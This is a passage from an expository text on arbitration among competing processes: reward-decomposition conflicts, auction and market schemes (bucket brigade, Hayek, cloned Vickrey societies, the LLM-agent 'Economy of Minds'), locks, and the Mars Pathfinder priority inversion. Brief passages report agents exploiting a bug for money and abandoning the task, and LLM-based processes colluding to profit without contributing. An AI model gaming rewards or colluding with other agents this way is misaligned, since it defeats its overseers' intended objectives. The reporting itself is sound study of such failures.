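The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays and again postpones work. It therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

Sarsa does not help here. If the agent will play on every later day and the values accurately reflect this, working today is worth 0.3 for the work process and 0.5 for the play process, since play only starts tomorrow. That totals 0.8, compared with 1.00 for playing today. If the agent were going to work on every later day, playing today would be worth 3.20 and working 3.00. Playing today has the higher total in both cases, so an agent without memory has no stable way to keep working. The guarantee for Q-decomposition therefore depends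 on a shared discount factor.

Pitis proves that no rule of this kind can avoid the conflict under the following conditions:

- The preferences of each process, and those of the composite agent, follow the standard axioms of expected utility and do not depend on past events.
- The composite agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow.
- If every process is indifferent between two options, so is the composite agent.
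- The rule works for any set of processes, and each process can make a difference to the result.
- The agent has at least three different policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

To meet the first and third conditions, the rule must be a sum with fixed weights. After one step, each process's part of the sum has shrunk by its own discount factor. The weights can therefore stay fixed only if all the processes have the same discount factor, which contradicts the condition that the rule works for any set of processes.

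Giving all the processes the same discount factor removes the problem. If their time preferences differ, the agent can instead keep a record of the past. Pitis does this by multiplying each process's weight by its discount factor after every step, which requires only one extra number per process. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan.

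The remedy gives the first day's preferences control over all later days. Play's weight keeps shrinking relative to work's, so the agent would never play again, even if its preferences changed. Pitis suggests moving the weights partway back towards the current preferences at each step. In one calculation, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. If it follows only its current preferences, it plays for five steps and then once every ten, which is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If the old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays once every ten. This plan is worth 3.105 by the same standards, close to the maximum of 3.200.

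## Auctions for the right to act

Under the rules described so far, a process that overstates its values can gain control of the output without giving anything up. An auction can make the winner pay for each turn in control. These payments can also pass part of a final reward back to the processes that made it possible.

### A robot auction without payments

Some auctions charge bidders nothing. Towle and Nicolescu's *An Auction Behavior-Based Robotic Architecture for Service Robotics* describes one for a robot that runs errands and can receive new ones at any time. Processes bid for the motors they need, and each motor has its own auction, so the camera can turn for one process while the wheels drive for another. The auctions run on every control cycle, so a new errand can interrupt an old one.

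A bid is the average of several scores, such as nearness and urgency. The nearness score is

1 − distance / (the largest distance that any bidder reports).

If two targets are 4 and 10 metres away, their scores are 0.6 and 0. If the robot then drives 1 metre towards the nearer target and stays 10 metres from the other, the scores become 0.7 and 0. Progress raises the winner's bid, so the robot persists with its target without a separate bonus. The urgency score stays low until about a fifth of the time is left, then rises steeply.

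In one simulation run, the robot was heading for two known targets when it detected a green marker that it also had to find. It opportunistically stopped to centre itself on the marker, then drove on. In another run, two targets had urgent deadlines, so the robot drove past the marker and dealt with it after the targets.

The first version switched back and forth between targets because each process submitted the straight-line distance as well as the distances along two axes. This counted nearness several times, much as Tyrrell's first fusion network counted the same hunger three times. Later versions counted distance once. Towle and Nicolescu also tested the system on a Segway robot in university corridors. Noise in the colour detector caused some switching, but the robot still finished its errands. They did not compare the auction with another rule, so the tests show that it works but not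 whether it works better than the alternatives.

This auction does nothing to discourage false bids. If a process had a faulty sensor that always reported a distance of zero, it would get the top nearness score on every cycle, and winning would never lower its later bids.

### The bucket brigade

In 1985, John Holland described a payment scheme called the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. The competing processes were simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Each rule had a store of money, which it used to bid for a turn. The rules that won a turn paid their bids to the rules that had won the previous one.

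Suppose a task has three steps and pays a reward of 10 after the last. Process A can do only the first step, B only the second and C only the third. Each winner pays its own bid. A has no predecessor, so its payment goes to the system. The table shows what happens as higher-bidding competitors that can do the same jobs replace C, then B, then A.

| | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
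|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| A new C bids 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| A new B bids 8 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A new A bids 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first, C keeps almost the whole reward. Its profit is large enough that a competitor can bid 9, and that money goes to B. Competition for B's job then drives up the bids for it, so most of the money passes to A. In the last row, each bid is close to the reward still to come, which is also what a Q-value estimates. A and B never receive reward directly from the world, but they earn money because they lead to a state that C will pay for.

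Processes also lose money when they make mistakes. For example, a process that outbids B and leads the system into a dead end pays A more than 8 and gets nothing back, because no process can profit from acting there.

Holland's systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Several rules could be active at once and share a reward, so a rule could gain just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson experimented with a simplified system and found that competition between bids did not improve performance.

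### The Hayek machine

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) proposed a stricter market, the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. One process at a time owns the whole world. Only the owner can act, collect rewards and sell the world to the next process.

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version whose processes are small, randomly generated programs. In each auction, every process simulates its own actions and estimates the value of the resulting state. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward along with the next winning bid. Rich processes create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes processes whose money falls below their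 starting capital.

The market depends on two rules. Payments between processes neither create nor destroy money, and no process has to sell at a loss. The process that currently owns the world can keep it by outbidding the others, which costs nothing because it pays itself. If every process accepts only profitable deals, a new one can make money only by increasing the total that the system earns from the world.

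One of the test problems was Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. Baum and Durdanovic list the winning bids for a puzzle that paid 13. The profits below exclude taxes and the share that goes to each process's creator.

| Auction | Winner | Bid | Money received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
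| 3 | 1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | 1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 | −0.853 |

The bids rose as the solution got closer. Process 1198 bought the world from process 1006, kept it for another turn and slightly overestimated the reward. It lost 0.741 on this puzzle but made money on others.

A chain like this can last only if, on average, each winning bid is followed by a higher one, so bids work differently from priorities. A programmer might give an obstacle avoider a bid of 9 so that it always wins in an emergency. If the next winner then bids 2 to resume wandering, the avoider loses 7 every time it saves the robot and soon goes bankrupt. It should bid slightly less than 2, which is enough to win if the alternatives lead to a crash and bid low for that reason.

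Hayek's main test was Blocks World, in which it has to copy a stack of coloured blocks, with only two other stacks as workspace, and then declare the job finished. The only reward comes at the end. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. A neural network trained on an easier version managed 8 blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves single programs, managed 4 or 5. Both Hayek and the neural network had a ready-made function that counted correctly placed blocks. Without this function, Hayek still solved problems with stacks of about 50 blocks.

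Bids, not a programmer, set the order in which Hayek's processes acted. Most processes bid roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks their actions would leave. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of moving blocks, and the one that made the most progress bid highest. If a wrong block lay low in the stack, the stackers' bids were all small, so a "cleaner" with a fixed bonus in its bid won and removed some blocks. Once the copy was complete, most actions would have spoiled it, so a "closer" won and declared the job finished.

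Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke their principles. When they drew each winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, an owner could no longer refuse to sell. Under this rule, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. When processes could obtain money from outside the market, or through a bug, they did so and stopped cooperating on the task. High taxes left a population of essentially random programs.

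Useful programs were still hard to find, even with good accounting. Hayek unscrambled about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because each further step needed a longer piece of code than random mutation was likely to produce.

### Why bidding the true value is best in a second-price auction

In Hayek, a process pays what it bids. If control is worth 10 to a process and it bids 10, it gains nothing by winning. It does better to bid less, but how much less depends on the other bids. If the highest of those is 6, its best bid is just above 6.

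In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If control is worth v to a process and the highest competing bid is m, the process gains v − m by winning and 0 by losing. Its own bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it pays.

- If m is less than v, winning is profitable, and a bid of v wins.
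- If m is greater than v, winning would bring a loss, and a bid of v avoids it.
- If m equals v, winning and losing both bring 0.

Bidding v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it gives the best possible result whatever the others do. Bidding above v changes the result only when m lies between v and the exaggerated bid. For example, a process that values control at 10 but bids 13 against a competitor's 12 wins control but ends up 2 worse off than if it had lost. Bidding below v changes the result only when the process gives up a profitable win.

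### Bids that equal Q-values

This proof covers a single auction. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to tasks with many steps, in which each process can perform one action. A process's "societal Q-value" is the total future reward if that process acts now and the best process acts at every later step. If every process bids its societal Q-value, the highest bidder always has the best action, so the composite agent behaves optimally.

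If the value of control to each process were simply this Q-value, a second-price auction would make bidding it a dominant strategy. But the processes do not know their Q-values at the start, so Chang and colleagues let later bids stand in for them. The winner at time t receives

utility = reward + γ × (highest bid at time t + 1) − (second-highest bid at time t),

where γ is the discount factor. Losers receive 0. The first two terms are the value of winning, and the third is the price. The value has the same form as the Q-learning target, with the next winning bid in place of the next Q-value.

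This weakens the guarantee. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10, and γ is 1. Control is worth 10 now if the next winner bids 10, but only 3 if the next winner bids 3, in which case a process that bids 10 may lose money. Bidding the Q-value is therefore best if the other processes also bid theirs, but it may not be best otherwise. When they all bid their Q-values, no process can gain by changing only its own bid, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

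In a task with a fixed last step, the stronger argument still holds if it is applied backwards from that step. At the last step, the value of control is just the reward, so truthful bidding is dominant. If the processes bid truthfully there, the values at the step before are also fixed, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step.

The auction can also have bad equilibria. Chang and colleagues give an example in which control is worth 1 to one process and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100 and paying 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the worse process keeps control.

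The same bids create a market bubble. The previous winner receives the highest bid, 100, while the current winner pays the second-highest bid, 0. This mismatch creates 100 units of money and makes actions that lead to this state look far more valuable than they are.

To prevent this, Chang and colleagues give every action at least two identical processes, or clones. When two clones make the highest bid, the second-highest bid equals it, so the current winner pays what the previous winner receives. Overbidding also becomes expensive. If both clones of the first process bid 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1.

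Chang and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium in this "cloned Vickrey society", but the processes are not guaranteed to learn it. For example, if one clone bids 100 and every other process bids 0, no process would gain by changing its bid. In the main experiments, each pair of clones shared one neural network and drew its bids from the same distribution, which makes such a lopsided result unlikely.

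In one experiment, *Chain*, the society started at the left end of a row of six positions and earned 0.8 if it reached the right end within 20 steps. Societies without clones did not find the best policy. The society that learned fastest had clones, and each winner in it paid the second-highest bid to the previous winner. Its bids also came closest to the true Q-values.

The failures had different causes. When societies without clones used the second-highest bid both as what the winner paid and as what the previous winner received, that bid often came from the process that moved the wrong way. The payment shrank at each step back from the goal, and the bids fell almost to 0. When the previous winner received the highest bid but the next winner paid only the second-highest, bubbles appeared even with clones, and the process that moved left outbid the one that moved right. Small errors are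 enough to reverse the order of the bids because the two moves are worth nearly the same. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used, moving right from two steps before the goal is worth 0.792, and moving left is worth 0.776.

### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) replaced Hayek's small programs with agents built on large language models. All the agents in a population use the same model with fixed parameters, but they differ in their prompts (written instructions), bids and wealth. Most agents can do only part of a task, such as planning, checking or using one search tool.

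An auction takes place at each step of a task:

1. Every process reads the current state of the work and decides whether its wake-up condition holds. The condition is part of its prompt, and the language model answers yes or no.
2. The process with the highest bid among those that answered yes wins. A random draw settles ties.
3. The winner pays its own bid to the previous winner and performs its action. The first winner pays the system.
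4. When the task ends, the last process to act receives a reward that depends on the result.

During training, the processes also pay rent at regular intervals, so those that never do anything useful go bankrupt. The system deletes bankrupt processes. It adds new ones in two ways. In exploitation, a language model slightly changes the prompt of a rich process. In exploration, it rewrites the prompt of a bankrupt or poor process to correct its mistakes. During testing, the auctions continue, but all payments and changes to the population stop.

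The first time a newcomer wakes up, it sets its bid slightly above the highest bid among the other awake processes, and this bid never changes. The newcomer therefore wins its first auction, which protects it from starvation long enough to show whether it is useful.

Even when each bidder's bid is fixed, the winning bid can approach the value of acting because bidders enter and leave. Suppose control in some situation brings in an average of 10, the current winner bids 6, and each newcomer bids 0.5 more than the current winner. The first newcomer bids 6.5 and keeps an average of 3.5 per win. Later newcomers bid 7, 7.5 and so on. One that bids 10.5 loses an average of 0.5 per win until it goes bankrupt, so the highest surviving bid ends up just below 10.

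This works less well when a process wakes up in several situations, because it has to make the same bid in all of them. Suppose process P wakes equally often in two situations, receives 12 in the first and 4 in the second, and bids 7. Its average profit is 1, so it survives if the rent is low. In the second situation, another process would receive 6 but bids only 5, so it always loses to P. A newcomer with the same ability would have to bid more than 7 to win, and would lose money because it would receive only 6. The mistake lasts until P's descendants develop a stricter wake-up condition or P disappears.

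Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available process if good newcomers keep arriving, but the proof counts only what a process earns in one recurring situation, so it does not rule out P's profits from other situations. The theorem of Chang and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires second prices and bids that match the Q-value in every state. Another theorem in *Economy of Minds* shows that the auction performs almost as well as an ideal coordinator if all the bids are close to the true Q-values, but it assumes that the market has already brought them that close.

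### What the market contributes

The main result is on MATH, a set of competition math problems. A population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B started with planners, executors and verifiers, each limited to short outputs. Training on 100 problems raised its accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%. A single agent that could write full solutions scored 51.9%. On Finance-Agent-Bench, which asks questions about company filings, accuracy rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks. A single agent with all the tools scored 45%, and a group of agents that debated scored 50%.

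The 57.0% is from the best run. In a later comparison of different settings, the same system averages 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. For their science tasks, Qi and colleagues averaged over checkpoints taken during training. If they did the same for MATH, the mean includes half-trained populations and understates the final one's score. Even so, comparing the population's best result with one published score for the single agent is not good evidence that the population is usually better.

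Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system on the finance benchmark.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The test set has only 20 questions, so each is worth 5 percentage points. Removing the auction lowers the score by 4.5 points on average, or about one question. Removing exploration lowers it by 26.5 points, or more than five questions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts and keeping the successful ones. The market may still help with that, because wealth determines which prompts survive.

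The population also outperformed single agents on other tasks. In a search for efficient settings for an AI chip, it averaged 39.3 on a measure that combines energy and delay, where lower is better. A single agent with the same model scored 43.1. When the task was to reduce the cost of sending data between cloud services, the population's average cost was 673, compared with 930 for a program that evolves code with a single agent. Repeated attempts by several agents without a market resulted in a cost of 999, which suggests that extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

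The populations use a lot of computation because every process checks its wake-up condition at every step. Twelve processes running for 10 steps make about 120 checks to produce 10 actions. In *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, John (2026) reports that the team still plans to compare such populations, at equal cost, with a single stronger model and with a single model given more computation.

The science tasks show how the composite agent's behaviour can change while the auction rule stays the same. An early success on a physics problem took ten turns, with repeated exchanges between an executor and a verifier. A later success on protein purification took only three: one process planned, another solved the problem and a third wrote the answer. By then, the executor's prompt included instructions to compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and to substitute the result back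 into the equations. Verifiers were still in the population, but none woke up. The trend is uneven, since the first success also took three turns and a later one took ten.

### Monopoly, bubbles and collusion

A process that can do everything might take over the market and turn the population back into a single agent. To test this, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four finance tools to a population of processes with one tool each. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, but only one generalist remained for the rest of training. Two types of specialist grew to between five and eight processes each.

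Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts developed. The generalist's prompt accumulated broad advice, such as checking every figure and covering every year. A specialist in company filings learned to avoid particular errors, such as confusing a total with the figure for one division. This is one test on one benchmark, and a stronger model might be able to follow both kinds of advice. Frozen bids also make monopoly harder, because a rich process cannot use its wealth to raise its bid. In Holland's scheme, bids grew with wealth, so past success made further wins more likely.

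Frozen bids limit bubbles for a similar reason. Suppose two processes keep undoing each other's work and selling the world back and forth. If they can raise their bids, each profits as long as the other pays more next time, although neither earns anything from the task. With frozen bids of 5 and 6, the first gains 1 on every exchange and the second loses 1 until it goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues also tried bids written by the language model, equal bids for everyone and bids proportional to wealth, but frozen bids worked best.

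Bankruptcy is a weaker defence against collusion, because payments within a group cancel out. Suppose process U buys B's work for 8 and resells it unchanged for 9 to C, which then collects a reward of 10. Together, U and C pay 8 and receive 10, so both survive although U contributes nothing. Qi and colleagues prove that a colluding group will disappear if every part of it that could survive loses money trading with outsiders. They acknowledge that a group that breaks even or profits may persist, or even become a monopoly.

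A new process can break up such an arrangement. One that can do C's job directly after B would bid slightly more than U's 8, collect the 10 and leave U without income. This requires a mutation that produces the right process and a wake-up condition that lets it bid at the right moment.

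## Locks and the resets of Mars Pathfinder

The auctions described above choose a new winner at every step. But a process that is halfway through changing shared data has to finish before another process uses that data, and operating systems use locks to enforce this.

Suppose a shared count of arrived parcels stands at 10, and processes A and B each have to add one. A reads 10, and B also reads 10 before A writes its result. Both then write 11, so the count is one parcel short. Each program works correctly when it runs alone, and the fault appears only when their steps overlap in this way, so thousands of tests may miss it.

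If the processes use a lock, A takes it, reads 10, writes 11 and releases it. B can't take the lock until A releases it, so B reads 11 and writes 12. A critical section is the code a process runs while it holds the lock, and mutual exclusion is the guarantee that only one process at a time can be in that section. Checking that the lock is free and taking it must be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two processes could both find the lock free and take it.

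A lock guarantees little else. A process that ignores the lock can still write to the data. If the system always gives a released lock to the waiting process with the highest priority, a low-priority process may never get it. If the process holding the lock crashes, those waiting for it wait forever unless the system takes the lock away, and the next holder may then find the data only partly updated.

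### Deadlock

Two processes can also block each other permanently. Four conditions have to hold at once for this to happen, as Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) explained in *System Deadlocks*:

- Each resource can have only one holder at a time.
- Processes keep what they hold while they wait for more.
- Nothing can take a resource away from its holder.
- The waiting forms a circle, in which each process waits for something that the next one holds.

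*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) gives an example with two locks. Process B takes lock 2. Process A, which has a higher priority, interrupts B and takes lock 1. A then tries to take lock 2 and has to wait, so B runs again. B tries to take lock 1 and has to wait too. Neither can continue, because each is waiting for a lock the other holds.

Removing any one condition prevents deadlock, but each remedy has a drawback. If processes have to request all their locks at once, they hold some of them long before they need them. If a process has to give up its locks whenever the system refuses it another, two processes may repeatedly take and give up the same locks without getting any work done. Programmers can also agree on a fixed order for taking locks. If A and B both have to take lock 1 before lock 2, they can't end up waiting for each other, but everyone who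 writes code for the system has to know the order.

### How a medium-priority process delays a high-priority one

A computer that uses both priorities and locks has two arbitration rules. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that shares out the processor, runs the ready process with the highest priority. A lock stays with whichever process took it first. The two rules conflict when a high-priority process needs a lock that a low-priority process holds. This problem is called priority inversion, and Sha and colleagues credit Lampson and Redell's *Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa* (1980) with the first discussion of it.

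Suppose a low-priority process holds a lock and needs 1 more millisecond to finish with it. A high-priority process asks for the lock and has to wait. A medium-priority process that doesn't use the lock is ready to run for 50 milliseconds. The scheduler compares the medium process with the low one and runs the medium one.

| Rule | Runs first | Runs next | High-priority process waits |
|---|---|---|---|
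| Plain lock | Medium, for 50 ms | Low, for 1 ms | 51 ms |
| Priority inheritance | Low, for 1 ms | High | 1 ms |

Under priority inheritance, a process that holds a lock temporarily takes on the highest priority of any process waiting for that lock. The medium process then cannot interrupt the low one. If two more medium processes arrive with 50 milliseconds of work each, the wait grows to 151 milliseconds with a plain lock but stays at 1 millisecond with inheritance.

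### What happened on Mars

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its computer began to reset itself. Glenn Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, described the cause in an email entitled *What really happened on Mars?*

A single processor controlled the spacecraft. A data bus, a shared set of wires, connected it to several instruments and worked in cycles of 125 milliseconds. In each cycle, the bus first carried its traffic. A process called bc_dist then distributed the results, and another called bc_sched set up the traffic for the next cycle. Apart from one process belonging to the operating system, VxWorks, the priorities were:

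| Priority | Process |
|---|---|
| Highest | bc_sched, the bus scheduler |
| Second | Entry and landing |
| Third | bc_dist, the data distributor |
| Lower | Other spacecraft functions |
| Lower still | Science, including imaging and weather |

Most processes read their bus data from a memory area with two buffers, so one process could write a new copy while others read the old one. The weather process instead received its data as messages through a pipe, a channel between processes that VxWorks provides. To wait for messages, it called the VxWorks function select(), which used a lock to protect an internal list. Sending a message through the pipe required the same lock.

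The resets happened in four steps:

1. The weather process was about to release the lock when medium-priority processes interrupted it.
2. The data distributor woke up, tried to send new weather data, and had to wait for the lock.
3. The medium-priority processes kept the processor busy, so the weather process could not release the lock.
4. The bus scheduler woke up, found that the data distributor had not finished, and reset the computer.

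The bus scheduler thus acted as a watchdog, a check that restarts a system when something essential stops working. It triggered a reset whether the data distributor had crashed or was only waiting for a lock. The reset preserved the data already collected but cancelled the spacecraft's current commands, so the rest of the day's work had to wait until the next day.

The team's list ranked data distribution third and weather near the bottom. But while the weather process held the lock, the spacecraft in effect put medium-priority work first, weather second and data distribution last. Nobody had chosen this order or could have found it by reading the list alone, because it also depended on a lock inside purchased software and the timing of an interruption. One of the lowest-ranked processes could therefore stop the whole spacecraft's work for a day.

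A different version of the story became popular first, through Jones's (1997) report on a talk by David Wilner of Wind River, the company that makes VxWorks. In that version, one long-running communications task caused the delay, each reset lost data, and the engineers repaired the software through a debugging tool they had luckily left switched on. Reeves replied that the collected data had survived, that the team had left its debugging tools in deliberately, and that it had used a separate, specialised procedure for the repair. Reeves's account is more reliable on these points. He also admitted that he had briefed Wilner without his notes and got details wrong.

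### Finding and fixing the fault

The Spokesman-Review's *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, which reported a second reset in just over three days, gave a simpler explanation. It quoted a spokeswoman at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who compared the reset to asking a personal computer "to do too many things at once". Controllers planned to schedule activities one after another. This probably made resets less likely, because heavy medium-priority work was part of the cause, but it did not remove the conflict over the lock.

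At JPL, engineers repeatedly ran the same activities on a copy of the system, using a tool that recorded events such as messages and interruptions. The bus scheduler was already programmed to stop the recording when it detected this error. The fault reappeared in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the inversion obvious. According to Jones, only one engineer was still there when the fault recurred early in the morning.

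VxWorks already offered priority inheritance, but Wind River had switched it off for the lock in select() to save time. The engineers could switch it on by changing one stored setting, but that setting applied to every lock of this kind created afterwards, so the change could have affected other parts of the spacecraft. Wind River concluded that the loss of speed would be minimal and that select() would work as before as long as only one process waited for any given source of messages, which was true on Pathfinder. After extensive tests, the team sent the changes to Mars. According to an interview with Reeves in Dr. Dobb's (1999), the spacecraft carried two copies of its software, and the team always kept one original intact in case a repair went wrong.

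*NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) described the repair as raising the priority of the task that could not finish. Priority inheritance raises it only while the task holds a lock that a higher-priority task needs. A permanent increase would have let its routine weather work interrupt more important work.

The weather team had stopped its round-the-clock measurements and resumed them on the mission's 18th Martian day, after the repair. *The Latest Weather Report from Mars* (1997) put the year's lowest average pressure on day 14, 15 or 16, but the gap left the date uncertain. The resets did no lasting damage to the mission. The lander worked three times longer than planned, according to JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission* (1997).

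The fault had appeared before the landing, but the engineers could not reproduce it and gave it a low priority while they worked on the landing software. They also knew the spacecraft could recover from a reset. McHale quotes a JPL engineer who said the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once. The data rates on Mars then exceeded the highest the team had tested. Jones reports that engineers had decided against inheritance because the bus task was too urgent to slow down. Reeves denies that anyone made such a decision. The team had protected other locks against inversion and missed this one.

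### How long a process can wait

Sha and colleagues proved that, with priority inheritance, a process waits for at most min(n, m) critical sections, where n is the number of lower-priority processes that can delay it and m is the number of locks that can delay it. If there are three such processes and four such locks, the limit is three. Each lower-priority process can cause a delay only once, because it returns to its own priority when it leaves its critical section. The proof assumes that the processes share one processor and that something else prevents deadlock.

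The delays can still add up. Suppose a low-priority process holds lock A and needs it for 3 more milliseconds. A medium-priority process interrupts the low-priority one and takes lock B, which it needs for 4 milliseconds. A high-priority process that needs both locks then starts and has to wait 3 + 4 = 7 milliseconds.

The priority ceiling protocol, which Sha and colleagues also introduced, avoids this. Each lock has a ceiling, the highest priority of any process that may ever use it. A process can take a lock only if its own priority is above the ceilings of all locks that other processes hold. In the example, both ceilings equal the priority of the high process. While the low process holds lock A, the system therefore does not let the medium process take lock B, even though lock B is free. The high process later waits for at most 3 milliseconds.

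Under this protocol, a process never waits for more than one critical section of a lower-priority process, and deadlock cannot occur. In the earlier deadlock example, the system would refuse lock 1 to process A while process B held lock 2. B would then take lock 1 as well, release both locks when it finished, and let A continue. But processes sometimes wait for a free lock when there is no danger, and someone has to work out in advance which processes may use each lock.

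### The case against inheritance

*Against priority inheritance* (Yodaiken, 2004) argues that inheritance tempts programmers to skip that analysis. If one lock holder is waiting for a second lock, whose holder is waiting for a third, the delays add up, and a new process that seems unrelated can lengthen the chain. Inheritance also needs a holder whose priority the system can raise. If a lock holder is waiting for a message from a pipe, the system may be unable to identify the sender.

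Yodaiken also found an error in the 1990 rule for restoring priorities. Suppose a process with priority 1 takes lock A and then lock B, and a process with priority 9 asks for lock A. The holder rises to priority 9. When it releases lock B, the rule returns it to the priority it had before it took B, which was 1, although it still holds lock A. A process with priority 5 can then interrupt it, which causes the inversion again. Sha and colleagues mention in a footnote that the priority may fall at this point, but they do not treat this as a problem. A correct system has to recalculate the priority from all the processes still waiting, which takes more time and more complicated code.

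For short critical sections, Yodaiken prefers to forbid all interruptions until the process has finished the section. He also recommends avoiding shared data where possible, for example by using several buffers. Most of Pathfinder's processes already received their bus data through two buffers, and the fault arose in the one process that did not.

Locke (2002), in *Priority Inheritance*, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He accepted most of the technical points but not the conclusion that designers should avoid inheritance. Forbidding all interruptions, he wrote, is like turning every traffic light in a city red whenever one car crosses a junction. Ceilings suit systems whose designers know which processes use each lock. Inheritance doesn't require that knowledge, and it can add no overhead when no other process tries to take the lock. In a test on a heavily loaded computer,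 switching on inheritance reduced the largest timing error of a periodic task from 76,492 microseconds to 52. Locke's company sold the operating system in the test, and Yodaiken's company sold a rival, so both had a commercial interest.

Pathfinder gives each of them some support. Priority inheritance stopped the resets, and a designer could hardly have set a priority ceiling for a lock without knowing that the lock existed. But inheritance was available from the start and did not help until somebody found the lock and turned inheritance on for it.

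Priority inheritance can fail on a computer with several processors. Suppose a lock holder can run only on processor 1, which is busy with a process of priority 7, while a process of priority 5 on processor 2 waits for the lock. The holder inherits priority 5, which is too low to interrupt the priority-7 process. *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (2019) describes a proposal to let the holder move to processor 2 and run there in place of the waiting process.

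### Why hardware can hesitate

Locks on such computers also depend on hardware that decides which of two requests came first, however close together they arrive. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can be guaranteed to make such a choice within a fixed time.

The argument uses Buridan's ass. One bale of hay lies at position 0 and another at position 1, and the ass starts at position x between them. Its position after t seconds is Aₜ(x). An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, which here means a small enough change in the starting position changes the later position only slightly. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. So for any t, there are starting positions from which the ass has not reached either bale after t seconds.

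In a circuit, voltages take the place of positions. If 0 volts means that processor 1 gets the lock and 5 volts means that processor 2 gets it, the arbiter's output can hover near 2.5 volts, which engineers call metastability. Some circuits may read this voltage as 0 and others as 5, so both processors could act as if they had the lock.

Adding a rule such as "if undecided, choose processor 1" does not help, because the circuit must still detect that it is undecided. Random noise usually tips a balanced circuit to one side, but it can also push a circuit that was about to decide back towards the middle. Fixed priority has the same problem, since the arbiter must still determine whether the higher-priority request arrived in time.

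A system can avoid indecision if it does not need a discrete choice. Lamport gives the example of a person who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and takes half of each. Fusion rules similarly blend motor commands. When a blend would be unsafe, as when a driver must steer around a tree in the road, a driver who slows down enough to stop in time can hesitate for a long time without hitting it.

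Many engineers found the problem hard to believe. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport repeats a story about a reviewer who rejected an early paper on the problem. The reviewer reasoned that every expert would know about such an important problem, but he was an expert and had never heard of it. Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the cause.

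Designers make such failures rare by giving the arbiter more time. A well-designed circuit moves away from the midpoint exponentially, so the chance that it is still undecided after time t is roughly proportional to e^(−t/τ), where τ depends on the circuit. Suppose τ is 0.05 nanoseconds, the chance equals e^(−t/τ), and the arbiter makes 100 million decisions a second. If it has 1 nanosecond for each decision, it fails about once every five seconds. With 2 nanoseconds, it fails about once every 75 years.

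The extra time need not slow the computer down much. For example, when a device sends an interrupt signal, the computer can decide whether to respond after the third instruction from now instead of after the current one. It could also wait until the arbiter finishes, which would usually be a very short time. But most computers start each instruction on a clock pulse, so their designers accept a tiny chance that the arbiter will not finish in time.

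## Language-model agents that share one repository or cluster

Processes in an operating system usually hold a lock for far less than a second. An LLM agent, a large language model that calls tools and reads the results in a loop, can spend minutes between reading a file and changing it. If it holds a lock all that time, the other agents have to wait, but if it doesn't, they may change the file before it finishes its edit.

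A team of language-model agents shares a single output when its members all change the same thing for one user, such as a repository (the stored code of a project), a cluster of computers or an account. Each agent keeps a private record of what it has read and done, but the user ends up with one program or one running cluster. Agents can write to different files at the same time, so this output allows more parallel work than a robot's wheels do. But each file has only one current version, and the files have to work together.

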